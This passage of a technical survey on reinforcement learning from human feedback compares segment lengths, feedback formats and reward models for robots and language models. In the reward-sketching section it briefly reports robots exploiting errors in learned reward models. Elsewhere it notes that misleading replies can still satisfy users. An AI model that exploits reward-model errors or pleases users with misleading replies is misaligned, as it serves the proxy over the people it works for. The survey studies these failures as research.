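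Simulations agreed with both results. Du and colleagues used 100-step episodes with $r_{\max}=0.5$ and cut them into between 1 and 100 segments. With thumbs up or down as feedback, regret over 30,000 episodes fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. In a smaller task with noisy totals, the number of segments hardly affected regret over 1,000 episodes. With one segment per episode, the exponential factor in the thumbs up or down task is about 72 billion, while the largest possible regret over 30,000 episodes is 3 million. The guarantee is therefore uninformative in that case, and the only evidence comes from the simulation. Agents with more segments also received more labels, up to a hundred times as many.

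Other theoretical work supports the finding about totals, with a qualification. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows how to convert any algorithm that learns from recorded step rewards into one that learns from episode totals, reducing efficiency by a factor at most polynomial in the episode's length. That factor can still be large, since the square of 100 steps is 10,000. The paper also extends the analysis to Bradley–Terry comparisons. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that using one label per episode reduces efficiency even in a task with two actions and no chance events, purely because many rewards are compressed into one number.

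### From ratings to comparisons

A thumbs up or down judges one segment against a fixed standard, whereas a preference query compares two segments with each other. In the example behind the lower bound, whole-episode ratings tell us almost nothing, but whole-episode comparisons are informative. If the rater compares the episode worth 10 with the one worth 9, the gap is 1 and the rater prefers the better episode 73% of the time, well away from the flat part of the curve. If the rater compares 10-step segments worth 1 and 0.9, the better one wins only 52.5% of the time. By the Fisher information formula, one whole-episode comparison here gives about 79 times as much information as one segment comparison.

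Comparisons reach the flat part of the curve when the two episodes differ greatly in value, such as when one is worth 10 and the other 0. This often happens early in training, or when a program picks pairs at random. Pairing behaviours of similar quality can reduce the problem, but people in *CLARIFY*'s human tests found such pairs harder to judge.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents SE-POPO, an algorithm that learns online from comparisons of language-model responses and has a guarantee that doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the reward. Earlier guarantees for such algorithms did, and researchers had conjectured that this might be unavoidable. The exponential that Du and colleagues found is therefore a reason to avoid thumbs up or down on long episodes, but much weaker evidence against comparing them.

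### Larger tasks and unequal cuts

The bounds of Du and colleagues grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a robot with a camera. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended the theory to tasks in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. The number of features then takes over the role of the number of states and actions. For thumbs up or down, they proved a lower bound on the order of

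$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Hr_{\max}}{2m}\right)d\sqrt{Km},$$

which removes the slack $c_0$ but requires $r_{\max}$ to be at least one half. For noisy totals, the upper and lower bounds are both about $d\sqrt{HK}$, again without $m$. Having to learn how the environment works adds further terms to the guarantees but leaves the effect of segment length the same.

Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode after seeing it but before receiving any ratings. A designer might hope to gain from this by cutting at natural boundaries, such as the moment when a robot finishes one subtask and begins the next. In their guarantee, a segment of length $\ell$ contributes a cost of

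$$e^{\ell r_{\max}}+2+e^{-\ell r_{\max}},$$

and regret grows with the square root of the summed costs. This cost curves upwards, so one long segment costs more than several short ones save. Take 100 steps with $r_{\max}=0.1$, cut into four. Four segments of 25 steps have a total cost of 57, while one of 70 and three of 10 have a total of 1,114, which makes this part of the bound 4.4 times as large.

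For a given number of segments, equal lengths therefore minimise the dominant part of the bound. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal lengths. They also do not account for the possibility that a person may find a complete subtask easier to judge than a clip that starts halfway through one.

In simulations of 24-step episodes, regret fell substantially as the number of segments rose from 1 to 24. With four or six segments, regret was lowest when the segments were equal in length and especially high when one segment was very long. Because $r_{\max}$ was only 0.1, the exponential factor ranged from 3.3 down to 1.05. The agent with 24 segments also received 24 ratings per episode instead of one, so the extra ratings may account for much of the improvement.

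### When the budget is the amount of behaviour viewed

Designers are often limited by rater time rather than by the number of episodes. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) analysed this case in *SP3O* by fixing the total number of steps that raters view. Their SP3O algorithm trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Several raters compare each pair of segments, and the algorithm converts the share who prefer the first into an estimated difference in return. It then makes the actions in the better segment more likely.

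Assmus and colleagues assume that raters judge by a discounted form of bootstrapped return, and that their guess of what the same policy will go on to earn is wrong by at most $\nu$. If raters view $N$ steps in segments of length $L$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{N\,(1-\gamma)^2}}\;+\;\nu\,\gamma^{L-1} .$$

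The first term is sampling error. Longer segments use up the budget faster, so the estimate averages over fewer of them. The second term is the rater's error about the future, which matters less in a long segment because discounting gives less weight to whatever comes after it.

With $\gamma=0.9$, $\nu=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and $N=10{,}000$, the two terms are:

| Segment length | Sampling error | Error about the future | Total |
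|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 10.00 | 10.19 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 3.87 | 4.48 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.35 | 2.21 |
| 41 | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

With a budget of 10,000 steps, the best segment length is about 41 steps. With a budget of only 100 steps it is about 15, but the bound is then 9.7, which guarantees almost nothing because rewards between 0 and 1 give a policy a value between 0 and 10. Shorter segments also work better when raters are more accurate. If their error about the future is at most 1 instead of 10, the best length for the 10,000-step budget falls from 41 to 15.

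The bound counts only the steps viewed, but every answer also carries the fixed overhead $c$ from the cost formula, so short segments take more labour than the bound suggests. The bound also treats each segment as having a numerical score, which leaves out the flat part of the logistic curve. That part still affects the algorithm itself: if every rater prefers the same segment, the conversion gives an infinite gap.

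Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots, one four-legged, one running and one swimming. They compared it with Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, which learn from whole episodes. Each algorithm updated its policy 100 times and recorded ten episodes per update. SP3O used segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, and its pairs contained the same total number of steps as those of Online DPO and P3O. The results are averages over 100 runs.

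As episodes became longer, SP3O improved on the four-legged and swimming robots and held steady on the running one. The other methods mostly held steady or got worse, although Online DPO also improved on the four-legged robot. In the longest episodes, SP3O beat every other method on every robot with at least one of its three segment lengths.

The rater in these tests was a program that judged each segment using rewards the robot earned after the clip ended, which a person watching the clip would not know. Assmus and colleagues also rescaled the returns of whole episodes so that a given difference in average reward produced the same preference probability at every episode length. Answers therefore did not become more predictable as episodes grew longer, and the rivals' decline must have other causes, such as weaker credit assignment or the smaller number of pairs.

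The program also gave far more answers than people could supply, answering 50 times for each pair. With 1,000-step episodes, Online DPO and P3O used 225,000 answers over all of training, while SP3O with 5-step segments used 45 million. At the illustrative overhead of 2.5 seconds per answer, the overhead alone would take 156 hours for 225,000 answers and 31,250 hours for 45 million, not counting the time spent watching. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain.

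Assmus and colleagues tested the predicted trade-off in a further experiment on the running robot. They tried segments of 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the bound predicts.

They also applied the method to text, with sentences as segments. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to continue provocative prompts without producing toxic text. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. Online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations, while SP3O compared randomly paired sentences from them. The preferences came from Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. A text was preferred if its score was at least 0.05 lower than the other's.

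Over five runs of 2,000 steps, SP3O reached lower toxicity than Online DPO for the same drift from the original model, and did about as well as P3O. When the continuations grew from 64 to 128 and 256 tokens (words or parts of words), SP3O took fewer training steps to reach low toxicity, while the other two took more. Longer continuations contain more sentences, so SP3O had more pairs to learn from at each step. But the trade-off between toxicity and drift stayed similar for all three methods, so the shorter format sped up learning but did not produce a better model.

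Toxicity suits this format because a program can usually detect it from a single sentence. But the program would score a remark as harmless if it were cruel only as a reply to the previous sentence.

### When the budget is the number of answers

Experiments that fix the number of answers tend to favour longer segments. Knox and colleagues used three-step segments in nearly all their work on the delivery van, but in one test they varied the length from 1 to 20 steps. They generated 30 random versions of the task and collected between 3 and 3,000 simulated answers for each length. The simulated rater judged by either partial return or segment regret, with or without random errors, and the learning system always assumed the formula the rater used. They then counted the tasks in which the learned reward led to a near-optimal policy.

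The table shows the average rank correlation between segment length and this success rate, where 1 means the success rate always rose with length and 0 means no relationship.

| Simulated rater | Rank correlation | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, no errors | 0.80 | Large |
| Partial return, with errors | 0.51 | Smaller but visible |
| Segment regret, no errors | 0.25 (not significant) | None visible |
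| Segment regret, with errors | 0.47 | Minor |

Knox and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which answers about longer segments are harder to use but cover more transitions and more unusual combinations of events. Segment length mattered less under regret, perhaps because regret already reflects where a move leads. With error-free answers, regret gave better results than partial return at lengths up to 6 and similar results at 20.

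Some of the gains under partial return may come from early endings, which make it possible to detect a constant added to every step's reward. A one-step segment never ends early, but a segment of 20 random moves by a van on a small grid often does. A designer could get this part of the benefit with less effort by adding a few early endings to a set of short segments.

*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers who want different things, tried segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps with a fixed 300 queries per teacher. The method still worked with shorter segments, but longer ones improved the results. The paper suggests that the extra context may have helped the reward model. Segment length affected the results more than replacing random queries with ones the reward model was unsure about.

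Segment length can also matter after the rater has finished answering. *PAWS* (2026) trained a model on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, then used it to improve a policy in segments of 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps. Across ten simulated robot tasks, shorter segments at this stage gave worse policies, although the human answers were the same. The paper also measured how well the updates preserved the expert's ranking of behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.22 when the updates treated segments as units and 0.05 when they treated steps separately. Both are low, which suggests that the model had learned little from the 500 answers about how much each step contributed.

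In both the delivery-van and *LEMUR* tests, longer segments gave raters more to watch for each answer. A 20-step comparison covers 20 times as much behaviour as a one-step comparison, so these results don't conflict with Assmus and colleagues' finding that short segments do better when the viewing budget is small. For people, the relevant budget depends on both the number of answers and the amount watched, because each answer takes a fixed amount of effort plus viewing time.

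### When the clip leaves out the rewarded state

The theoretical results and the robot and delivery-van simulations all assume that the rater's answer reflects the rewards the agent actually earned. In the models of Du and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, the probability of a thumbs up depends on the segment's true total reward, however short the segment is. Raters in SP3O can misjudge what happens after a clip, but not what happened before it. In the delivery-van simulation, the map shows everything that affects the van's reward.

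This assumption fails in the robot nurse example, because the rater is equally likely to choose either 20-step clip under both reward A and reward B. The answer therefore gives no information about how the chart should affect the decision. A formula that assumes a well-informed rater would still score the query as highly informative, because the logistic curve is steepest at even odds, where $p(1-p)$ is largest.

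Adding a missing-history term to the SP3O bound would change the advice about length. The error about the future shrinks smoothly as segments grow, but the error about the chart doesn't shrink until a segment is at least 38 steps long and starts in the right place. Collecting more answers would reduce the sampling error but not the error about the chart. These results can help a designer choose among lengths that already include the rewarded state, but they can't show that a shorter segment is safe when it leaves that state out.

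## Formats between the short segment and the whole episode

A rater can learn what the chart showed without watching the nurse's whole episode if the designer shows the missing moment before the clip or describes it in words. The designer can also ask many questions while the rater watches one episode through. Other formats keep the whole episode but collect more from it than a single choice.

### A lead-up or a caption

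A lead-up shows the rater the steps that reveal the hidden state before the steps they have to judge. A caption describes the hidden state in words, for example "This patient has already had a pill today". In both cases the rater picks the better clip as usual, and the Bradley–Terry formula adds up rewards over the judged steps only.

Suppose each of the nurse's steps lasts one second, the two clips play side by side, and each caption takes two seconds to read. With the illustrative overhead of 2.5 seconds from the cost formula, the times per answer are:

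| What each clip shows | Time per answer | Rater knows about the earlier dose |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 31–50 | 22.5 s | No |
| Steps 31–50 with a caption | 26.5 s | Yes |
| Steps 1–5, then 31–50 | 27.5 s | Yes |
| Steps 3–50 without a break | 50.5 s | Yes |
| The whole episode | 62.5 s | Yes |
| Steps 39–40 with a caption | 8.5 s | Yes |

Captions save the most time because they let the designer shorten the clip. They also fix the identifiability problem. If reward A is correct, raters prefer a clip with a pill to one without 73% of the time when the caption says the patient has not had one, and 5% of the time when it says the patient has. Without the caption, both figures are 50%. The reward model needs the caption as an input too; otherwise it has to give both kinds of patient the same score.

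The main weakness of captions is that somebody has to know which fact matters. A caption about earlier doses doesn't help if the patient is allergic to the pill. An incorrect caption is worse than none, because the rater then answers confidently about the wrong situation. Captions may also steer people. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed a score beside each clip, raters' choices moved towards the score. Similarly, a rater who reads about an earlier dose may guess that the designer disapproves of a second one.

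A lead-up depends less on the designer's wording, but the rater has to use it as information without judging the robot's behaviour in it. If the robot bumps into a bed during the lead-up and the rater marks the robot down for it, the formula wrongly attributes the penalty to the later steps.

When both clips continue from the same moment, the rater needs to watch the lead-up only once. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) used a similar format in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but only to test agents. They took 162 scenarios from recorded interactions in a simulated house, had each agent continue every scenario ten times, and asked people whether each continuation succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) proposes comparing batches of partial episodes that share a starting state. Comparing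 batches also reduces the influence of luck, since a bad policy may produce one good run. Both approaches need an environment that can return to a chosen state, which is often impractical with a physical robot.

### Many questions about one episode

A designer can also have the rater watch one episode and judge individual steps along the way, so the rater takes in the context only once. If a 60-second episode contains ten actions worth asking about and each answer takes two seconds, the session lasts 82.5 seconds, or about 8 seconds per answer. Showing the whole episode again for each question would take more than ten minutes.

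Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) used this format in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* to train agents on video games. Every few episodes, their program replayed a recent one in an interface like a video player. The trainer could pause the replay, change its speed, and label actions "good" or "bad", skipping any they didn't want to judge. To allow for reaction time, the program applied each label to every frame shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds before the trainer gave it.

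The agent learned from both the labels and the game's own score, without a separate reward model, by adjusting its estimate of each action's value. A "good" label raised the action's value relative to the others until it ranked highest. A "bad" label on the agent's top-ranked action pushed its value below that of the next best by a fixed margin. "Good" therefore meant that no other action was better, and a trainer who used it for an acceptable second-best action misled the agent.

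In a test on a driving game, human trainers labelled for at most 30 minutes per session and gave an average of 2,405 labels, or one every 0.75 seconds. That is faster than the 1.5 to 3 seconds per action that people in the earlier EEG experiment preferred, so the count may include labels copied to neighbouring frames. In another version, trainers also marked the objects that explained their judgement, such as a car ahead. Software outlined and tracked the objects, so trainers mostly just deselected the irrelevant ones. They still gave 2,026 labels in the same time, and the agents learned considerably better.

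Guan and colleagues ran each version only three times and did not compare their format with questions about isolated steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shared context helped. Ten answers about one episode are also less useful than ten about different episodes, because they cover similar situations and repeat any misunderstanding the rater has about that episode. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people struggle to stay consistent when they judge one piece of behaviour at a time, because they have nothing to compare it with.

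### Marking progress and setbacks

Abramson and colleagues trained their agents using comparisons within a single episode. In a simulated house, a person gave an agent instructions or asked it questions for five minutes. Two such sessions could involve different rooms, tasks and conversations, which made them hard to compare, so raters watched one recording and clicked wherever the agent made progress towards its current goal or moved away from it. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, raters marked picking up the roll as positive and dropping it on the floor as negative.

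The reward model gives each moment $t$ a utility $U(x_{\le t})$, based on all the images and dialogue up to that point. A positive mark between moments $t$ and $t'$ counts as a preference for the later moment, with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(U(x_{\le t})-U(x_{\le t'})\big)} .$$

A negative mark counts as a preference for the earlier moment. The model is trained on pairs of moments where all the marks between them have the same sign. In some pairs, one moment is just before a mark and the other is just after it, and the model can fit these only if the utility changes near that mark. The agent's reward for a step is the change in utility, $U(x_{\le t+1})-U(x_{\le t})$, so its total reward for an episode is the utility at the end minus the utility at the start.

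Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Watching every episode once at normal speed would take about 30,000 hours, which works out to one mark for every 21 seconds of viewing. An agent trained on imitation and the learned reward succeeded in 89% of live interactions, or 93% of the human success rate, and did significantly better than an agent trained on imitation alone. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation-only agent. The marks therefore contain useful information, but the experiments did not test them against comparisons of segments or whole episodes.

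In the nurse example, a rater who has seen the chart can mark the pill as progress for one patient and a setback for another. The utility can represent the difference because it depends on the whole history. But a mark records only a direction, so a double dose and a dropped towel each count as one setback.

Abramson and colleagues also worry that raters mark what is easy to judge at the time and overlook long-term consequences. A robot told to deliver a cup may have to put it down to open a door, and raters may mark this as a setback. After enough such marks, the robot may avoid putting the cup down and never get through the door. Asking for judgements over longer stretches would help, but it would give the agent fewer marks to learn from.

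Kaufmann and colleagues describe a related format from 2018, in which a person divides an episode into good and bad parts. This lets the person label many steps with a few cuts, though a harmless step in a bad part may be labelled bad.

### Drawing a curve

*Reward sketching* collects a judgement for every moment. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. The rater moves back and forth through a video of a robot arm and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the robot is to finishing its task. Where the curve enters a band at the top of the graph, the robot has succeeded. One person can label hundreds of frames per minute this way.

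Raters largely agreed about which moments in an episode were better, but often used different scales. The reward model therefore learned mainly from the order of frames within each episode. If a rater's curve was more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, training pushed the model to score the first frame at least 0.1 higher. A separate part of the loss pushed the scores of successful frames above 0.9 and those of all other frames below 0.7. In a 200-frame episode, a curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1 gives about 12,900 usable pairs of frames. Because these pairs all come from one drawing, they contain far less information than 12,900 separate answers would.

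People sketched 1,201 episodes for the task of stacking a green object on a red one. Cabi and colleagues used the resulting reward model to score about 37,900 episodes, most of which nobody had sketched, and trained the robot on those scores. Under normal conditions, it stacked objects in 60% of trials and lifted them in 80%, with ten starting positions for each task. In another experiment, 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches were enough for a robot to learn to insert a USB key. Its success rate passed 80% within eight hours.

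Early reward models gave high scores to some undesirable behaviour, and the robots learned to exploit these errors. Annotators sketched the episodes where this happened and the team retrained the model, usually two or three times per task. Cabi and colleagues also say that sketching suits only some tasks, because progress is hard to draw for walking, which repeats the same movements, and for tasks where speed matters.

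Treating progress as reward can also favour a robot that stalls over one that finishes the task. Ignoring discounting, a robot that stays at 0.6 progress for 200 steps gets a total reward of 120, while one that spends 150 steps at 0.3 and the last 50 at 1 finishes the task but gets only 95. Rewarding the change in progress, as Abramson and colleagues do, gives the first robot nothing for waiting and the second 0.7 for moving from 0.3 to 1.

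The reward model for sketches also had no memory and scored each image separately. A rater could draw a drop in the curve when the nurse gives a second dose, but the model could not connect the drop to the chart.

### Grading a whole episode

The rater can also watch a whole episode and score it on a scale with several levels. A score from 0 to 3 carries up to two bits, twice the maximum for a choice between two options. It may also help with a problem Du and colleagues identified: nearly every good episode gets a thumbs up. A finer scale can separate an episode worth 10 from one worth 9 if raters give them different scores.

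Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) analysed this format in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*. They describe an episode $\tau$ by a list of known features $\phi(\tau)$ and give each of the $K$ levels its own weights $w_i$. The probability of score $i$ is

$$P(y=i)=\frac{\exp(w_i\cdot\phi(\tau))}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\exp(w_j\cdot\phi(\tau))} .$$

The algorithm fits the weights to past scores, calculates the expected score of possible episodes and adds a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration. Its cumulative regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

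The proof assumes that the algorithm knows how the environment works, and the bound grows exponentially with the size of the weights. The proof also requires a certain matrix of features to be invertible. As defined, the matrix is never invertible, because adding the same vector to every level's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fixing one level's weights at zero should solve this, and Elahi and colleagues suggest a regularised estimate for when the matrix is not invertible.

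Because the features can describe the whole episode, the score can depend on something that happened long before the end. But someone has to choose those features. In the experiments, an agent had 50 steps to collect three coins on an 8 × 8 grid and reach a goal. The features included whether it had collected each coin, so whoever chose them had already done most of the credit assignment. The agent learned the task with four and with six levels, but more slowly when some scores were random. A program gave all the scores, whereas human raters may use the scale differently from one another, as they did when sketching.

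### Reward models that remember

A reward model can use context even when the rater gives only one answer about a long stretch of behaviour. In the standard formula, that answer pushes the score of every step in a segment equally hard. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) changed this in *Preference Transformer*, which uses the same type of neural network as modern language models. Their formula replaces the sum of step rewards with

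$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\,\hat r_t .$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the segment up to step $t$. The weight $w_t$ depends on the entire segment, and the weights add up to one. A rater's choice changes $\hat r_t$ in proportion to $w_t$. In the table-wiping example, suppose the network gives half the weight to the step where the glass falls and splits the rest evenly among the other 999. The rater's choice then changes the reward at that step about 1,000 times as much as the reward at any other step.

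The network has to learn the weights from the same answers by finding which events best explain people's choices across many comparisons. In one maze task, the weights rose sharply when a four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. After training, Kim and colleagues gave the agent the step rewards without the weights.

Preference Transformer's authors answered between 100 and 1,000 queries for each task themselves. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, agents in the maze tasks averaged 49 with Preference Transformer, 20 with a memoryless reward model and 59 with the true reward. Preference Transformer also trained a one-legged robot to do double backflips from 300 queries, which the memoryless model failed to do because it couldn't count rotations.

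In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on numerical scores for whole episodes. They used multiple-instance learning, where a label applies to a group of items and the model has to learn how each item contributed. Here the group is an episode and the items are its steps. A recurrent network updates a memory $h$ at each step and predicts a reward from the current state, the action and the memory. Training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards add up to the episode's score.

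In one of Early and colleagues' tasks, treasure is worth something only if the agent has already picked up a key, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. The memoryless model's predicted scores had a mean squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.4 for the best design that predicted each step's reward from memory. They also passed the memory to the agent, because where it should go depends on whether it has the key.

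Predicting the total reward accurately doesn't guarantee correct step rewards. Early and colleagues used a network that predicted only the total in a task where treasure gives the agent a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step afterwards. They then calculated step rewards from the change in the network's prediction after each step. This network's error on the totals was less than half that of a network that predicted the step rewards and added them up (3.2 against 7.3), but its error on the step rewards was almost 400 times as large.

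All the scores in these experiments came from programs that knew the relevant history. Swapping some of the labels at random made the models worse, but the models with memory usually outperformed the memoryless model until at least 30% of the labels were wrong.

### Reward models that look ahead

Memory of the past does not help when a bad decision happens to turn out well. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem, using the example of a choice between a safe option that earns 0 and a gamble with a 10% chance of a good result and a 90% chance of a bad one. In three of the four labelled comparisons, a winning gamble is preferred to either the safe option or a losing gamble. In the fourth, the safe option is preferred to a losing gamble. Gambles win far more often in these comparisons than in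 reality, so a standard reward model may rate gambling as good.

Hindsight preference learning has three stages:

1. A network learns from unlabelled recordings to summarise what tends to follow each state and action.
2. The reward model fits the raters' choices by giving each step a reward that depends on what happened next in the segment.
3. For every step in the unlabelled recordings, the system samples plausible futures and averages the reward over them.

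If gambling scores +1 when it leads to a win and −1 when it leads to a loss, its average score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The two scores come from the raters' answers and the probabilities from the unlabelled recordings. In 500 runs, the standard model rated gambling too highly almost half the time, while the hindsight model consistently preferred the safe choice. Both models predicted every answer correctly, so comparing their accuracy on the raters' choices would not have shown this difference.

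Gao and colleagues also reran the earlier methods on four sets of recordings of walking and hopping robots, using the human answers that Kim and colleagues had collected. The average scores were:

| Reward model | Original result | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 62.4 | 77.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| Hindsight | – | 90.0 |

In a rerun, Preference Transformer's lead over the memoryless model fell from 21 points to 3. Gao and colleagues found that implementation choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, could greatly affect performance. Results also varied a lot between runs. The rerun did not include the maze tasks, where the original lead was largest.

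The average depends on how well the robots in the recordings act. If they usually waste a promising position, the action that led to it will look worse than it should. Looking further ahead generally helped, but beyond a certain point performance fluctuated and declined, probably because the network summarised longer futures less well. The reward model also gets no information from after the segment ends, so it can't account for a later crash.

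### Why memory cannot replace what the rater did not see

Preference Transformer's memory covers only the length of one segment. With 20-step segments, the memory at step 40 no longer includes the chart from step 3. A designer could give the model the full recording, but this does not help if the rater watched only the segment.

Let $X$ be the chart, $V$ the clip the rater watched and $Y$ their answer. A rater who has only the clip to go on gives the same answer whatever the chart showed:

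$$P(Y\mid V,X)=P(Y\mid V).$$

Once the model has the clip, adding the chart cannot improve its predictions. With unlimited data, the best-fitting model's predictions do not depend on the chart, however much memory the model has.

In the earlier case where the pill was worth +2 to an undosed patient and −2 to a dosed one, raters of short clips preferred it 73% of the time, whatever the chart showed. A model with perfect memory of the chart fits these answers by scoring the pill +1 for everyone, and the robot learns to give everyone a pill. The model would predict the raters' answers perfectly, so testing it on more clips of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

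Early and colleagues assume that the hidden information is either something the person can detect or part of the person's own state of mind. Their model can then recover this information because it affects the scores. If the nurse's raters can see from a caption whether the patient had an earlier dose, they prefer the pill 88% of the time for undosed patients and 12% for dosed ones. A model with access to the chart can learn the rewards of +2 and −2 from those answers.

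## Steps, turns and whole transcripts in language models and agents

Designers of language models must also decide how much behaviour to show a rater. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, so each token is an action and the text so far is the state. An agent that uses a computer also acts outside the text, for example by opening a file or sending an email.

| Setting | Segment | Episode | What a segment on its own can hide |
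|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | One step of reasoning | The full solution | The problem and earlier steps |
| Chat | One reply | The whole conversation | Earlier requests, the user's reaction |
| Computer agent | One command or tool call | The whole run | Files, tool results, earlier instructions |

In standard RLHF for chatbots, raters compare two full answers to the same prompt. They can read everything the model wrote, and both answers start from the same state. Partial return, segment regret and bootstrapped return all lead to the same preferences if the episode ends with the answer.

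A complete answer is often only the start of a longer episode. If someone asks which laptop to buy, the episode also includes the purchase and what follows. A rater can read both recommendations in full but can't see whether the laptop the person buys runs the software they need.

### Step labels and final-answer labels

Researchers have compared short and long judgements most closely in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. *Outcome supervision* labels only that answer, while *process supervision* labels each step of the reasoning. These labels mark one solution as right or wrong instead of comparing two, but they involve the same trade-off between reducing labelling work and improving credit assignment.

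In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers labelled every earlier step correct and every step from the mistake onwards incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution. Marking one of six steps, or none, conveys up to 2.8 bits, compared with one bit for a right-or-wrong verdict. Each label covered a single step, but the annotators judged the steps with the whole solution in front of them.

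The team trained two reward models. The outcome model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the right answer. It needed no human ratings, because a program checked the answers to 96 sampled solutions per problem. The process model learned from the annotators' labels to predict whether all the steps so far were correct. There were few of these labels, so the process model started from the outcome model's parameters.

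The table shows how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a reasoning error. For every row, the system generated 96 solutions to each problem and selected one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| How the language model learned | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
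| From human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the step labels, and they differ by less than one percentage point on each measure. That is small compared with the disagreement between raters, whose estimates of the 4.4% figure ranged from 0.6% to 8.3%. Learning from human-written solutions made a much larger difference to the reasoning. One model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still calculated the right number of face masks.

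The outcome model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold in subjects other than mathematics, where a bad step can help earn a good rating.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later gave theoretical conditions under which this should happen. If a model writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a solution is correct, those thoughts must contain information about the individual steps when the model can't guess the verdict from superficial clues, it learns to predict the verdict accurately, and the verdict depends closely on whether the steps are right. The last condition often fails in conversation,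 since a misleading reply can still leave the user satisfied.

Lightman and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on a harder set of competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human step labels, some 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues collected, and released them as the PRM800K dataset. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems and significantly outperformed outcome supervision. Choosing which solutions to label also made the labels more useful.

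### Whether step labels are necessary

These experiments can't show whether outcome labels contain too little information or whether the algorithms use them badly. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie analyse learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with only a total reward. They fit step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then use them to estimate the value of a new policy. With high probability, the error is at most on the order of

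$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of recorded episodes and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one. $C$ measures how well the recordings cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the old policy did.

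Accurate totals limit the errors in the step rewards for each part of the episode. Within a single episode, errors can cancel if one step is scored too high and a later one too low. But in a Markov decision process, different routes can lead to the same state and then continue in different ways, and large errors can't cancel in all of these combinations. Learning from step rewards also depends on $C$, so using totals adds no more than the polynomial factor mentioned earlier.

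For text, $C$ can be enormous. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two options. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always picks the first option. If the state records only how many choices the agent has made, the new policy takes the first option at each step twice as often as the old one, so $C=2$. If the state is the entire text so far, the old policy produced the new policy's exact sequence only once in $2^{20}$ episodes, so $C$ is about a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that when a language model chooses token by token, $C$ essentially becomes this whole-sequence ratio. The guarantee is then too weak to be useful, but so is the corresponding one for step rewards, so the theorem doesn't settle whether step labels help with long texts.

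In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi studies a case where coverage worsens exponentially as episodes get longer. Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad early step, multiplying the signal by a factor $\eta$ below 1. If the signal starts at $\Delta^2$, then $n$ outcomes can reveal the quality of a step roughly up to

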